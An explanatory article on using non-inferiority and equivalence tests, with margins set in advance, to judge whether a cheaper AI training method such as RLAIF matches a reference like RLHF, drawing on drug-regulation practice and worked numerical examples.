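# Showing that a cheaper AI training method is as good as the reference: non-inferiority and equivalence testing

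## Why a non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equal

Researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that one treatment is not materially worse than another, and equivalence tests to show that two treatments are not materially different. Medical statisticians developed these tests to judge generic drugs and to compare new drugs with established ones. AI researchers now use them to check whether a cheaper training method does as well as the usual, more expensive one, called the reference method. The conclusion depends on the margin, which is how much worse the cheaper method can do before the loss matters. Researchers have to fix the margin before they see any results.

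Claims that need such a test are common in alignment, the effort to make language models behave as people want. The usual reference method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure, except that another language model compares the answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels and concluded that RLAIF can perform "on-par" with RLHF.

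Lee and colleagues had human raters compare the models. On a summarization task, the raters preferred the RLAIF model to the baseline, the model before either method was applied, 71% of the time, and the RLHF model to the baseline 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When the two were compared directly, raters preferred RLAIF in 50% of the summarization comparisons and 52% of the dialogue ones. Lee and colleagues reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, but they did not specify a margin. On a third task, harmless dialogue, 88% of RLAIF's answers were harmless, against 76% of RLHF's. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), repeats the conclusion that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization and dialogue.

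A non-significant difference is poor evidence that the cheaper method is as good as the reference, even though that may well be true. A meaningfully worse method could easily have produced the same result.

### What the ordinary test leaves open

Suppose a laboratory tests two models on the same 1,000 questions. The model trained with the reference method answers 74.0% correctly and the model trained with the cheaper method answers 73.0%, a difference of -1.0 percentage point. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. It depends on how often the two models disagree on individual questions, and in this example it is 1.30 percentage points.

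Write $\Delta$ for the true difference, cheaper minus reference, so that negative values mean a loss. The ordinary significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the data must overturn, and that assumption is equality:

$$H_0: \Delta = 0 \quad \text{against} \quad H_1: \Delta \neq 0$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, assuming the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. In the example, the result is 1.0/1.30 = 0.77 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.44, so the difference is far from significant.

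The 0.05 threshold limits the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis (a type I error) to 5%. It does not limit the probability of failing to reject a false one (a type II error), which depends on the size of the true difference and the precision of the experiment. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects its null hypothesis when the true difference has a stated size. If the cheaper method were truly 2 points worse, an experiment with a standard error of 1.30 would have a power of only about 34%, so it would find no significant difference about 66% of the time.

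A confidence interval presents the same information more usefully. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate and contains every true difference that the 5% test would not reject. In the example, it runs from -3.55 to +1.55, which includes 0, -2 and -3. The estimate is halfway between 0 and -2, so the result is as compatible with a loss of 2 points as with no loss.

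*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed, the same chance as if there were no difference. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points. The paper's other example is clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a significant effect on mortality, but the combined trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality.

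The same problem occurs in machine learning, where the sample consists of training runs instead of patients. Knopov and Shvai (2026) observe in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that claims of equal performance often rest on a non-significant difference between methods run two or three times each.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

The cure is to make the unwelcome possibility the null hypothesis, so that the data have to overturn it. For non-inferiority with a margin $m$, the hypotheses are

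$$H_0: \Delta \leq -m \quad \text{against} \quad H_1: \Delta > -m$$

The null hypothesis is now that the cheaper method is worse than the reference by at least the margin. Rejecting it shows that the cheaper method is worse by less than the margin, if it is worse at all. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the same null and alternative hypotheses with the signs reversed, so its null hypothesis is that control minus test drug is at least the margin.

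Reversing the null hypothesis also swaps the two types of error. A type I error now means accepting a method that is worse than the reference by at least the margin, and the test holds the rate of this error to a known level. A small or noisy experiment makes "no significant difference" easy to obtain. Under the reversed hypothesis, the same noise makes it harder to show that the cheaper method is good enough, so the burden of proof falls on whoever makes that claim.

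If the margin in the example is 2 points, the observed difference lies (-1.0 + 2)/1.30 = 0.77 standard errors above -2. The one-sided p-value is 0.22, so the laboratory cannot rule out a loss of 2 points.

Equivalence asks for more, since it limits the difference in both directions:

$$H_0: \Delta \leq -m \ \text{ or } \ \Delta \geq m \quad \text{against} \quad H_1: -m < \Delta < m$$

This null hypothesis has two separate parts, and the standard procedure tests each of them. Hence its name, two one-sided tests, or TOST. With $d$ for the observed difference and SE for its standard error, the analyst computes

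$$T_{-} = \frac{d + m}{\text{SE}}, \qquad T_{+} = \frac{d - m}{\text{SE}}$$

A large positive $T_{-}$ is evidence against a loss as big as the margin, and a large negative $T_{+}$ is evidence against a gain as big as the margin. The analyst declares equivalence at the 5% level only if $T_{-}$ exceeds 1.645 and $T_{+}$ is below -1.645. The p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two one-sided p-values. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), a study of probes that read a model's internal states, reports it this way. The *Equivalence Tests* page for the marginaleffects software shows the non-inferiority, non-superiority and equivalence p-values side by side. In the invented example, the upper test gives p = 0.01 and the lower test gives p = 0.22, so the equivalence p-value is 0.22.

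TOST needs no correction for multiple testing, although running two tests usually requires one. The true difference cannot be both below $-m$ and above $+m$, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. Wrongly declaring equivalence requires rejecting the true one, which happens at most 5% of the time because each test is run at the 5% level.

A little algebra turns TOST into something a reader can check by eye. The condition $T_{-} > 1.645$ is the same as $d - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -m$, and the condition $T_{+} < -1.645$ is the same as $d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < m$. The left-hand sides are the two ends of the 90% confidence interval. TOST at 5% therefore declares equivalence exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. For non-inferiority only the lower end matters. (With few training runs, larger values from the t distribution replace 1.645.)

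In the example, the 90% interval runs from about -3.1 to +1.1, so it crosses -2. Its half-width is 2.14 points, which is more than the 2-point margin, so the methods would have failed the equivalence test even if they had scored the same on the 1,000 questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a real case of about this size. Two ways of compressing one language model to 4-bit weights scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems, with a 95% interval from -2.24 to +1.34. Singh calculated that an equivalence test with a 2-point margin would have needed 2,730 problems to have 80% power, even if the two methods were truly equal.

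*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) established the reputation of TOST. Schuirmann worked at the FDA, which needed to determine whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream to the same extent as the original. Analysts at the time knew that a non-significant result was not enough to show this. They tested for a difference at the 5% level and accepted a non-significant result as equivalence if the estimated power to detect an important difference was at least 80%.

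The old rule, which treats two drugs as equivalent if their difference is not significant and the estimated power is adequate, can give badly wrong answers. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is adequate, so the drugs count as equivalent under the old rule. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant and the drugs no longer count as equivalent, although the more precise experiment shows that the difference is well inside the margin. Two one-sided tests (TOST) reverse both results. The imprecise study does not establish equivalence because its 90% interval reaches just past 20, while the precise study does.

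### Two conventions for the error rate

Drug regulators and AI researchers mostly use different thresholds. The FDA typically judges non-inferiority by a two-sided 95% interval, which corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the same interval and error rate to superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence. The draft excludes bioequivalence testing of generic drugs, for which Schuirmann studied TOST with a 5% error rate on each side.

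AI papers that use TOST generally keep the 5% level and the 90% interval that goes with it. Singh uses this interval, as does *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares ways of routing text through the parts of a large model. But *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) judges non-inferiority by the lower end of a 95% interval, and Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, use the 95% interval for non-inferiority and the 90% interval for equivalence. Clinical trials also vary. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares three non-inferiority trials, two of which used 95% intervals, while the third, on amoxicillin in children, used a 90% interval.

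Declaring equivalence from a 90% interval carries at most a 5% risk of doing so falsely, not 10%, because each end has its own 5% and only one end can be in error. A "95% bound" can mean either a one-sided 95% bound or one end of a two-sided 95% interval. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026), which tests a cheaper schedule for retraining text classifiers, reports one-sided 95% lower bounds, which are the lower ends of two-sided 90% intervals. The FDA's criterion corresponds to a one-sided 97.5% bound, which is one end of a two-sided 95% interval.

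In the invented example, choosing the 90% or the 95% interval makes no difference, because both lower limits, -3.1 and -3.6, are below -2. The choice can matter when the result is close to the margin. Suppose a more precise experiment had found a difference of -0.5 points with a standard error of 0.85. The 90% interval would run from -1.9 to +0.9, which is just inside the 2-point margin, but the 95% interval would run from -2.2 to +1.2, which is just outside it. The cheaper method would therefore count as non-inferior at the 5% level but not at the regulators' 2.5% level.

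Regulators use the stricter threshold because a wrong conclusion could put an ineffective drug on the market. A laboratory that plans to replace its safety training with a cheaper method has a similar reason to use a stricter threshold. For an ordinary comparison of research methods, 5% is defensible, provided the researchers chose it before seeing the results.

### The possible verdicts

The conclusion depends on where the confidence interval lies relative to the margin. The table uses invented 95% intervals for the difference in accuracy (cheaper method minus reference), with a margin of 2 points. The inconclusive row is the running example.

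| Verdict | Difference | 95% interval | Position of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | +1.5 | +0.4 to +2.6 | wholly above 0 |
| Non-inferior | +0.6 | -1.0 to +2.2 | wholly above -2, but contains 0 and crosses +2 |
| Equivalent | -0.2 | -1.4 to +1.0 | wholly between -2 and +2 |
| Inconclusive | -1.0 | -3.6 to +1.6 | contains both 0 and -2 |
| Inferior | -3.5 | -4.7 to -2.3 | wholly below -2 |
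| Detectably worse, yet non-inferior | -1.0 | -1.7 to -0.3 | below 0 and above -2 |

A superior or equivalent method is also non-inferior, but a non-inferior method need not be superior or equivalent. The FDA points out, for example, that a non-inferior drug may be better than the control, in which case the two are not equivalent. Non-inferiority is normally the right target for a cheaper training method, since a cheaper method that turns out better is also acceptable. Under Brom and Weigang's definition, a method achieves an efficiency gain when it is non-inferior and also uses less of some resource, such as computing time or human review, with a 95% interval for the saving that excludes zero.

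The inconclusive verdict is the one that papers most often report as parity. Brom and Weigang label it "no difference detected" and never read it as equivalence. A result can be inconclusive even when the estimated difference is inside the margin. Knopov and Shvai revisit an earlier comparison of two training methods whose scores differed by less than 0.006 on AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones. The margin was 0.01, but with only two runs per method, TOST gave p = 0.33. In simulations matched to those runs, the chance of certifying equivalence was about 3%. Failing to show equivalence does not show that the methods differ, either. Schuirmann noted that when a study fails to show two drug products are equivalent, another study of the same products could still do so.

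"Inferior" also needs care, because failing a non-inferiority test does not prove a loss. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), which tests a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning with a margin of half a point, therefore runs a second test in the opposite direction. The registered test checks whether the data reject a loss of half a point or more. The second test checks whether they reject the hypothesis that any loss is half a point or less, and only that rejection shows that the method is worse by more than the margin. Some writers also call a method inferior when its interval lies entirely below zero. An interval from -3.2 to -0.8, for example, shows a loss but leaves open whether it exceeds 2 points.

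A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, as in the last row of the table, because whether a difference exists is a separate question from whether it is large enough to matter. The FDA includes the same pattern among its illustrations of possible trial results. For example, *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether each of 12 models scored alike in the two languages, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 passed, but a standard paired test detected a difference for four of them, of at most 4.8 points.

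Experiments with enough items will often find a small but statistically significant difference like the one in the table, since two training methods seldom produce exactly equal accuracy. "On par" describes such a result poorly. A laboratory would do better to report that the cheaper method's accuracy is between 0.3 and 1.7 points lower, and that the laboratory had agreed beforehand to accept any loss under 2 points.

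## Setting the margin before the experiment

The running example used a margin of 2 points without justifying it. A laboratory needs to justify its margin, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. Drug regulators have a well-developed procedure for choosing a margin. They first estimate the reference treatment's benefit, then decide how much of it patients could lose without it mattering.

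### How drug regulators set a margin

The FDA calls the two quantities M1 and M2. M1 is the whole effect of the reference drug over a placebo, estimated cautiously from past trials. M2 is the largest part of that effect that doctors would accept losing, and it is usually used as the margin. M2 cannot exceed M1, because a new drug that falls short of the reference by less than M1 still does better than a placebo, but one that falls short by more may do nothing.

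Past trials have to supply M1 because a non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group. Researchers run such trials mainly when withholding an effective treatment would be unethical. The FDA's example is a trial that compared reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, with the older drug streptokinase. Together, earlier placebo-controlled trials showed that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. The clinical judgement was that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, which gave an M2 of 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in mortality that large, and the drug went on the market.

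This is the fixed-margin method. Let $h$ be the reference drug's estimated effect over placebo in past trials, $\text{SE}_H$ its standard error, and $q$ the fraction of the effect that the new drug must preserve. Then

$$M_1 = h - 1.96\,\text{SE}_H, \qquad M_2 = (1 - q)\,M_1$$

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives an example in its draft guideline. In past trials, the reference drug's estimated effect was 13 units, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16, so M1 is the lower limit, 10. If the new drug must preserve 60% of the effect, the margin is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units. The new drug passes if the 95% interval for its difference from the reference lies entirely above -4. A drug that passes preserves at least 60% of the effect, because the margin is calculated from the lower limit. If the true effect is 13 units, a drug that loses 4 units keeps 69% of it.

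The guarantee depends on what regulators call the constancy assumption, that the reference drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. If its effect has shrunk to 3 units, a new drug that is almost 4 units worse than the reference can pass and still be worse than a placebo. Regulators ask for a preserved fraction well above zero partly to protect against this.

The synthesis method uses no fixed margin and combines the old and new trials in one calculation. In the EMA's example, the new drug does 5 units better than the reference, which did 13 units better than placebo, so the new drug's indirect effect over placebo is 18 units. The standard errors are 3.06 for the new trial and 1.53 for the old ones. The synthesis method combines them as $\sqrt{3.06^2 + 1.53^2} = 3.42$, which gives an interval from 11.3 to 24.7. The fixed-margin method in effect adds them, 3.06 + 1.53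 = 4.59, which gives a wider interval from 9.0 to 27.0. The synthesis method therefore needs fewer patients, but it offers less protection if the constancy assumption fails. It also yields only a preserved fraction, not a margin in units that a doctor could judge in advance. Mütze, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimands and the Choice of Non-Inferiority Margin under ICH E9(R1)* that, for the EMA, only a fixed margin can show that a new treatment can safely replace the reference. The FDA is more permissive and accepts the synthesis method for M2, though it wants the fixed-margin method for M1.

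The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* is not yet in force. Its consultation closed on 31 May 2026, and its web page still listed it as a draft in August. The American guidance has been final since 2016.

### Measuring the gain in the same experiment

Training researchers can include an untreated baseline more easily than doctors can. Testing it harms nobody, and the model already exists because both training methods start from it. The EMA considers a trial with the new treatment, the reference and a placebo the best design scientifically, though often hard to justify ethically. With the baseline in the experiment, a laboratory can measure M1 directly on the same questions, so it doesn't need the constancy assumption. It can also check that the cheaper method beats the baseline and that the benchmark can show a difference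 between methods at all.

In the invented example, the baseline answers 64.0% of the 1,000 questions correctly, against 74.0% for the reference. The reference alone is right on 17% of the questions and the baseline alone on 7%, so the gain is 10 points. For a paired comparison like this one, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.17 + 0.07 - 0.10^2}{1000}} = 0.0152$$

or 1.52 points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 7.0 to 13.0 points, so M1 is 7.0. If the laboratory decides to preserve half of it, the margin is 3.5 points.

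The cheaper method scored 1.0 point below the reference, with a standard error of 1.30. The method passes using the 90% interval for the difference, which extends down to -3.14, but narrowly fails using the 95% interval, which extends to -3.55. At the regulators' stricter 95% level, the laboratory has ruled out a loss of more than about 50.5% of M1, when it needed to rule out a loss of more than 50%. The FDA suggests that ruling out a loss of 52% of M1 when the plan called for 50% may be acceptable, because such a small miss does not cast doubt on whether the drug works. It would rarely excuse a failure to rule out a loss of all of M1.

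Keeping half of the gain means scoring above 69.0%, the midpoint between the baseline and the reference. The cheaper method scored 73.0%, 4.0 points higher. If the laboratory keeps the item-by-item results of all three models, it can test directly whether that difference is reliably above zero. The standard error depends on how the three models' answers overlap, but it cannot exceed 1.30 + 1.52/2 = 2.06 points. The fixed-margin method in effect assumes this largest value, so the direct test is usually more sensitive. The laboratory has to choose between the two methods before it sees the scores.

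The baseline and the reference usually exist before anyone trains the cheaper model, so the laboratory can measure the gain, record the margin of 3.5 points with a date, and only then evaluate the cheaper method. If it has to test all three together, it can fix the rule in advance (half of the lower limit) and calculate the margin from the data.

Measuring M1 also shows when a margin is far too wide. If the reference improved on the baseline by only 1.5 points, a 2-point margin would be larger than the whole gain, and with enough questions the baseline would pass as non-inferior to the reference. The FDA rules out a margin above M1 even where doctors think a larger loss would be harmless, because a drug with no effect could pass.

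A laboratory that takes M1 from an earlier paper has the same problem as drug regulators, because an effect measured in percentage points can change with the baseline failure rate. The FDA gives the example of a drug that always cuts failures by a quarter. Where 80% of untreated patients fail, the drug lowers the failure rate by 20 percentage points, but where only 20% fail, it lowers it by 5. A margin taken from the first group could exceed the drug's entire effect in the second. Death rates after heart attacks were falling, so later trials of clot-dissolving drugs used the ratio of death rates to set the margin.

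Newer base models create the same difficulty. In the invented example, the reference removes 10 of the baseline's 36 points of error, or 28%. If it removed the same share of errors from a newer model that already scored 91%, it would gain only 2.5 points, and the old margin of 3.5 would be useless because it would exceed the whole gain. Mütze and colleagues make a related point about what a trial is designed to measure. They simulated 150,000 patients on a weight-loss drug and as many on placebo, and assumed that patients who had a disrupting event, such as a change of treatment, did no better afterwards than placebo patients. The drug's measured effect, and therefore M1, shrank as these events became more common. A training method's gain likewise depends on the prompts and the scoring rule, so a laboratory should measure it under the conditions of the actual comparison.

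### Deciding how much loss is acceptable

M1 is the upper limit on the margin, but it doesn't determine how far below that limit the margin should be. For heart drugs, the margin is often set at half of M1, partly because, as the FDA acknowledges, preserving more of the reference drug's effect would require impossibly large trials. For antibiotics, whose effects are large, margins of 10 to 15 percentage points are common.

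The EMA objects to justifying a margin by a preserved fraction alone. Preserving a fraction of the reference drug's effect helps to show that the new drug works, but not that the lost effect is acceptable for patients. If the reference drug has a very large effect, losing half of it is a large loss. The objection clearly applies to safety training as well. Suppose the reference method cuts a model's harmful answers from 60% to 2% on some set of dangerous requests. A method that preserved half of that effect could give harmful answers 31% of the time. Even one that preserved 90% could give them 7.8% of the time, nearly four times as often as the reference.

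The agency wants the margin to relate to outcomes that matter to patients, and it recommends asking experts and patient representatives. For a language model, this means working out how a lower score would affect users. If the benchmark resembles real use and the model answers a million questions a day, a loss of 2 percentage points means 20,000 more wrong answers daily. In a coding assistant whose output goes through automatic tests, most of those errors might only require a second attempt. Even a far smaller number would be unacceptable in a service that checks drug doses. The appropriate margin on the same benchmark can therefore differ between products, and a paper that claims parity in general should use a margin strict enough for the more demanding ones.

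Many benchmarks are not similar enough to any real use for this calculation. In such cases, a laboratory can still apply a test from the EMA, which expects a loss that doctors would call irrelevant to be smaller than a gain they would call important. If researchers in a field publish 1-point gains on a benchmark as progress, they cannot reasonably dismiss a 3-point loss on it as negligible. By that standard, the 3.5-point margin in the example looks generous, and the 2-point margin is easier to defend. When two justifications lead to different margins, the laboratory should use the smaller one.

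The spread between training runs is a weaker basis for the margin. If retraining the reference with a new random seed often moves its score by a point, it would be odd to require the cheaper method to match it to within a tenth of a point. But the spread measures how noisy the training is, and a noisy method can do harm too. Under this rule, a less reliable reference would also give a wider margin to the methods compared with it. And seed variation evens out over many runs, so it doesn't justify accepting a lower average score, which would persist.

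A laboratory may not be able to afford an experiment large enough for the margin it can justify. The EMA considers it bad practice to choose a wider margin just because a smaller experiment can test it, and says the researchers should instead admit that they cannot show what they set out to show.

### Whether a lower cost justifies a wider margin

People often switch to a new training method because it costs less, but under the European draft the saving would not justify a margin that allows a larger loss of performance. Although the EMA does not mention cost, it rejects any assumed advantage in another domain as grounds for a wider margin. A drug company that expects fewer side effects, for instance, should plan to show first that the drug works and then that it has fewer side effects. Once the trial has demonstrated that advantage, assessors can weigh it against a modest loss of efficacy.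 The FDA is more lenient and allows a wider M2 when the new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer serious adverse effects.

The European rule guards against the case where a drug gets a wide margin because the company expects fewer side effects, but the side effects turn out to be just as common. The drug would then have passed with a loss of efficacy that nobody would otherwise have accepted. This is less of a concern with training costs, because a laboratory usually has a good estimate of the cost before it scores any answers and can check the bill afterwards. It can also use the money it saves to improve performance. A laboratory that saves nine tenths of its labelling budget can spend the savings on more data or a larger model, which may recover more than the cheaper method lost.

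Even so, there are good reasons to keep cost out of the margin. The laboratory gets the savings from a method that gives users worse answers. Prices also change quickly, so a margin based on one laboratory's costs this year is of little use to another laboratory next year. Finally, "on par" is a claim about performance, and readers won't expect it to depend on the price of labels.

The European rule therefore suits claims of parity, but it is too narrow for deciding whether to switch methods. A method that costs a tenth as much and loses at most 3.6 points may be well worth adopting, and a laboratory can say so without calling the methods equal. If the laboratory believes that spending the savings on the cheaper method would make up the loss, it can test this by giving both methods the same total budget and applying the ordinary margin to the result.

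### One limit or two, and tighter limits for safety

A one-sided margin fits most comparisons of accuracy, but a two-sided margin is appropriate when a change in either direction would cause trouble. For example, if a laboratory runs its safety tests on a compressed copy of a model and then releases the original, a copy that behaves better than the original is as misleading as one that behaves worse. A two-sided margin also suits the rate at which a model refuses borderline requests, since more refusals make the model less useful and fewer may make it more dangerous. The EMA usually requires the two limits of an equivalence test to be symmetric, but for refusals a laboratory might sensibly allow a larger change in the less harmful direction.

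Safety outcomes often need a tighter margin than capability outcomes. The FDA generally sets a stricter M2 when a treatment failure is irreversible, and some of the worst model failures, such as helping someone carry out an attack, are irreversible too. A user who gets a wrong answer to a mathematics problem can often notice it and try again. A small rise in the average failure rate can also understate the increase in harm, because people who want harmful answers look for the requests that produce them and repeat those that work.

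A safety loss measured in percentage points can look smaller than it is. In the invented example, a 2-point loss raises the error rate from 26% to 28%, an increase of about a thirteenth. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests, a 2-point loss triples the rate. A laboratory can avoid this problem by setting the safety margin as a ratio, for example by requiring evidence that the cheaper method produces less than 1.25 times as many harmful answers as the reference. This requires a much larger test, because at a rate of 1%, 1,000 requests would yield only about ten harmful answers.

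Capability and safety need separate margins. A laboratory that averages them into a single score and applies a 2-point margin could accept a serious rise in harmful answers because the model got slightly better at mathematics.

### How the margin decides the verdict

This table applies four different margins to the same invented result.

| Margin | 90% interval (lower end -3.14) | 95% interval (lower end -3.55) |
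|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | fails | fails |
| 3.0 | fails | fails |
| 3.5 | passes | fails |
| 4.0 | passes | passes |

A researcher who had seen the result could choose a margin of 4 points, find a plausible argument for it, and report non-inferiority at the level regulators use. The EMA strongly discourages choosing or changing a margin after the fact, because it is hard to convince anyone that the data did not influence the choice. The FDA does not accept non-inferiority as a fallback for a trial that failed to show superiority if the researchers set the margin after they knew the results.

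Three AI studies from 2026 show how much the result can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared five routing designs by their cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. With a margin of 0.03, all ten pairs were equivalent. The largest difference between any two designs was 0.023, so at least one pair would have failed with a margin of 0.02. The confidence intervals typically extended about 0.008 either side of the estimate, so a pair would have had to differ by less than roughly 0.012 to pass at that smaller margin.

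The researchers justified 0.03 with two numbers from their own experiments. Two runs of the same design with different seeds differed by 0.013, and a standard router with over five times as many routing parameters beat the best of the five designs by 0.033. The margin lies between the largest difference among the five designs and the advantage of the standard router. It describes the results reasonably well but is a weak basis for a test, because a margin chosen to separate two groups of results will tend to confirm that they are separate. The study also shows that a margin on one measure does not carry over to another. When the researchers compared three of the designs on three question-answering benchmarks with a margin of 2 percentage points, only one of the nine comparisons passed. The models were too small to score much above chance on these benchmarks, so the failures are little evidence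 of whether the designs differ.

In the second study, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to adjust a loudspeaker's sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners rated its adjustments and those of a larger commercial model, GPT-4o mini, on a scale from 1 to 5. The small model scored 0.115 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. This interval lay within the margin the researchers had set, 0.25 points either way, so the models counted as equivalent. The researchers noted that a common rule of thumb, half the standard deviation of the ratings, would have given a margin of 0.44 points.

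Their margin is stricter than the rule of thumb, but that rule has the same weakness as one based on the spread between runs. The margin widens when listeners disagree more, whether or not they would mind the loss. At the stricter 95% level, the interval runs from -0.020 to 0.250, so it only just touches the margin, and it does so on the side where the small model is better. Only the lower end matters for deciding whether the small model can replace the larger one, and -0.020 is well above -0.25, so a one-sided test would have given a much clearer answer.

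The third study is the most open about its margin. Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, tested 24 files of a code-writing model, in four model sizes and at several levels of compression, on 542 programming tasks. Patodiya used a margin of 3 points, about 16 tasks, and stated that it was "chosen after seeing the data". Two arguments support this margin. It is smaller than 5.2 points, the smallest improvement from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one at the same level of compression. The verdicts would also have been the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

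The first argument is sound, since it compares the margin with a difference that users would care about. The second is less reassuring than it looks, because half a point is fewer than three tasks out of 542. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a 4-bit compressed file was at most 0.6 points worse than the uncompressed one and might have been up to 3.1 points better. It was therefore non-inferior but not equivalent, and with a slightly wider margin it would also have been equivalent. Readers can judge these results because Patodiya disclosed when the margin was chosen and where the verdicts would change. Disclosing both is the best option for anyone who did not set a margin before the experiment, but setting one beforehand is better.

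### Drift through successive comparisons

Even with a sound margin, quality can decline if each new method is compared only with the last one accepted. Suppose the laboratory in the example keeps its margin of 3.5 points and adopts a series of cheaper methods, each truly 1.5 points worse than the one before and so well inside the margin. After four replacements, accuracy has fallen from 74.0% to 68.0%. The laboratory has lost 6 of the original 10 points of gain, although its rule was to preserve half. After seven replacements, accuracy is 63.5%, below the untreated baseline.

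Such a series doesn't require unusual luck. With a standard error of 1.30 and a 90% interval, a method that is truly 1.5 points worse has about a 46% chance of passing each test. A laboratory that tries several cheap methods, each this much worse, will soon find one that passes and adopt it.

Recalculating the margin from each new reference slows the decline but does not stop it. If every method keeps at least half of its predecessor's gain over the baseline, three replacements can leave as little as an eighth of the original gain.

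The FDA limits this risk by requiring a reference drug whose effect is well defined, preferably by placebo-controlled trials. The latest accepted training method may have no such evidence if the laboratory has only compared it with its predecessor. The simplest safeguard is to keep testing new methods against the original reference, with the original margin, and to include the untreated baseline each time. When the base model changes, the old scores no longer apply, so the laboratory has to train the new base model with the original reference method. This gives up some of the savings, but the laboratory can do it once per base model and use the result for every cheaper method it tests on that model.

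## Checking that the evaluation could have shown a difference

A margin is only useful if the evaluation can detect a loss of that size. Suppose models trained with the two methods differ by 5 points in real use, but the laboratory compares them on questions that both find easy. The scores will be close, and the cheaper method will pass with almost any margin. Clinical researchers use the term assay sensitivity for an experiment's ability to show a difference between treatments if one exists.

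The European Medicines Agency points out that poor assay sensitivity makes treatments look more alike than they are. This makes it harder to show that a drug is superior, but doesn't increase the risk of falsely claiming that it is. It does increase the risk of a false claim of parity, because parity becomes easier to show. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, observe that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless".

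Their extreme example is a trial whose randomization is so flawed that half the patients in each group get the new drug and half get the old one. The two groups will then do about equally well whatever the drugs do, so the new drug will very probably pass. A comparison of training methods would have the same problem if a script loaded the same model file twice. The scores and every individual answer would match exactly, which should arouse suspicion because two separately trained models nearly always disagree on some questions.

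American drug rules have dealt with this problem since 1985. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a report that claims two drugs are similar should assess whether the study could have detected a difference, because similarity can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective".

### Why a larger test does not help

Reversing the null hypothesis protects against small experiments, but not against an insensitive evaluation, which can give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

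Suppose the laboratory in the invented example builds a second set of 1,000 questions. Of these, 200 are like the original ones, and the other 800 are so easy that all three models answer them correctly. The table shows the expected results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Question set | Baseline | Reference | Cheaper method | Reference minus baseline | Cheaper minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
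| Original | 64.0% | 74.0% | 73.0% | 10.0 (7.0 to 13.0) | -1.0 (-3.6 to +1.6) |
| Mostly easy | 92.8% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.4) | -0.2 (-1.3 to +0.9) |

With a margin of 2 points, the cheaper method's result is inconclusive on the original questions. On the easier set, the same models give a result that counts as equivalent, even at the regulators' stricter level. The easy questions don't distinguish the methods, but each counts as an agreement, so they shrink the difference to a fifth of its size and the standard error to less than half. Adding more questions in the same mixture would only narrow the interval around -0.2.

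The reference's gain over the baseline has fallen from 10 points to 2, so the margin is now as large as the entire gain.

### Three checks, in order

The first check is to include the untreated baseline as a third arm and confirm that the reference beats it. Researchers running a drug trial without a placebo group cannot prove its assay sensitivity from the trial itself, as the FDA acknowledges, so they have to argue from past trials. An AI lab can test assay sensitivity directly, using the same baseline results it uses to set the margin. Lee and colleagues' comparison of AI feedback with human feedback passes this check on summarization, where raters clearly preferred the human-feedback model to the baseline.

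Next, the laboratory should check that the reference beats the baseline by about as much as it has in earlier experiments. The European Medicines Agency expects the same of the reference drug in a three-arm trial. The 10-point gain in the invented example is reassuring if earlier experiments with the same base model and benchmark found about the same gain, but if they found 20 points, something is wrong.

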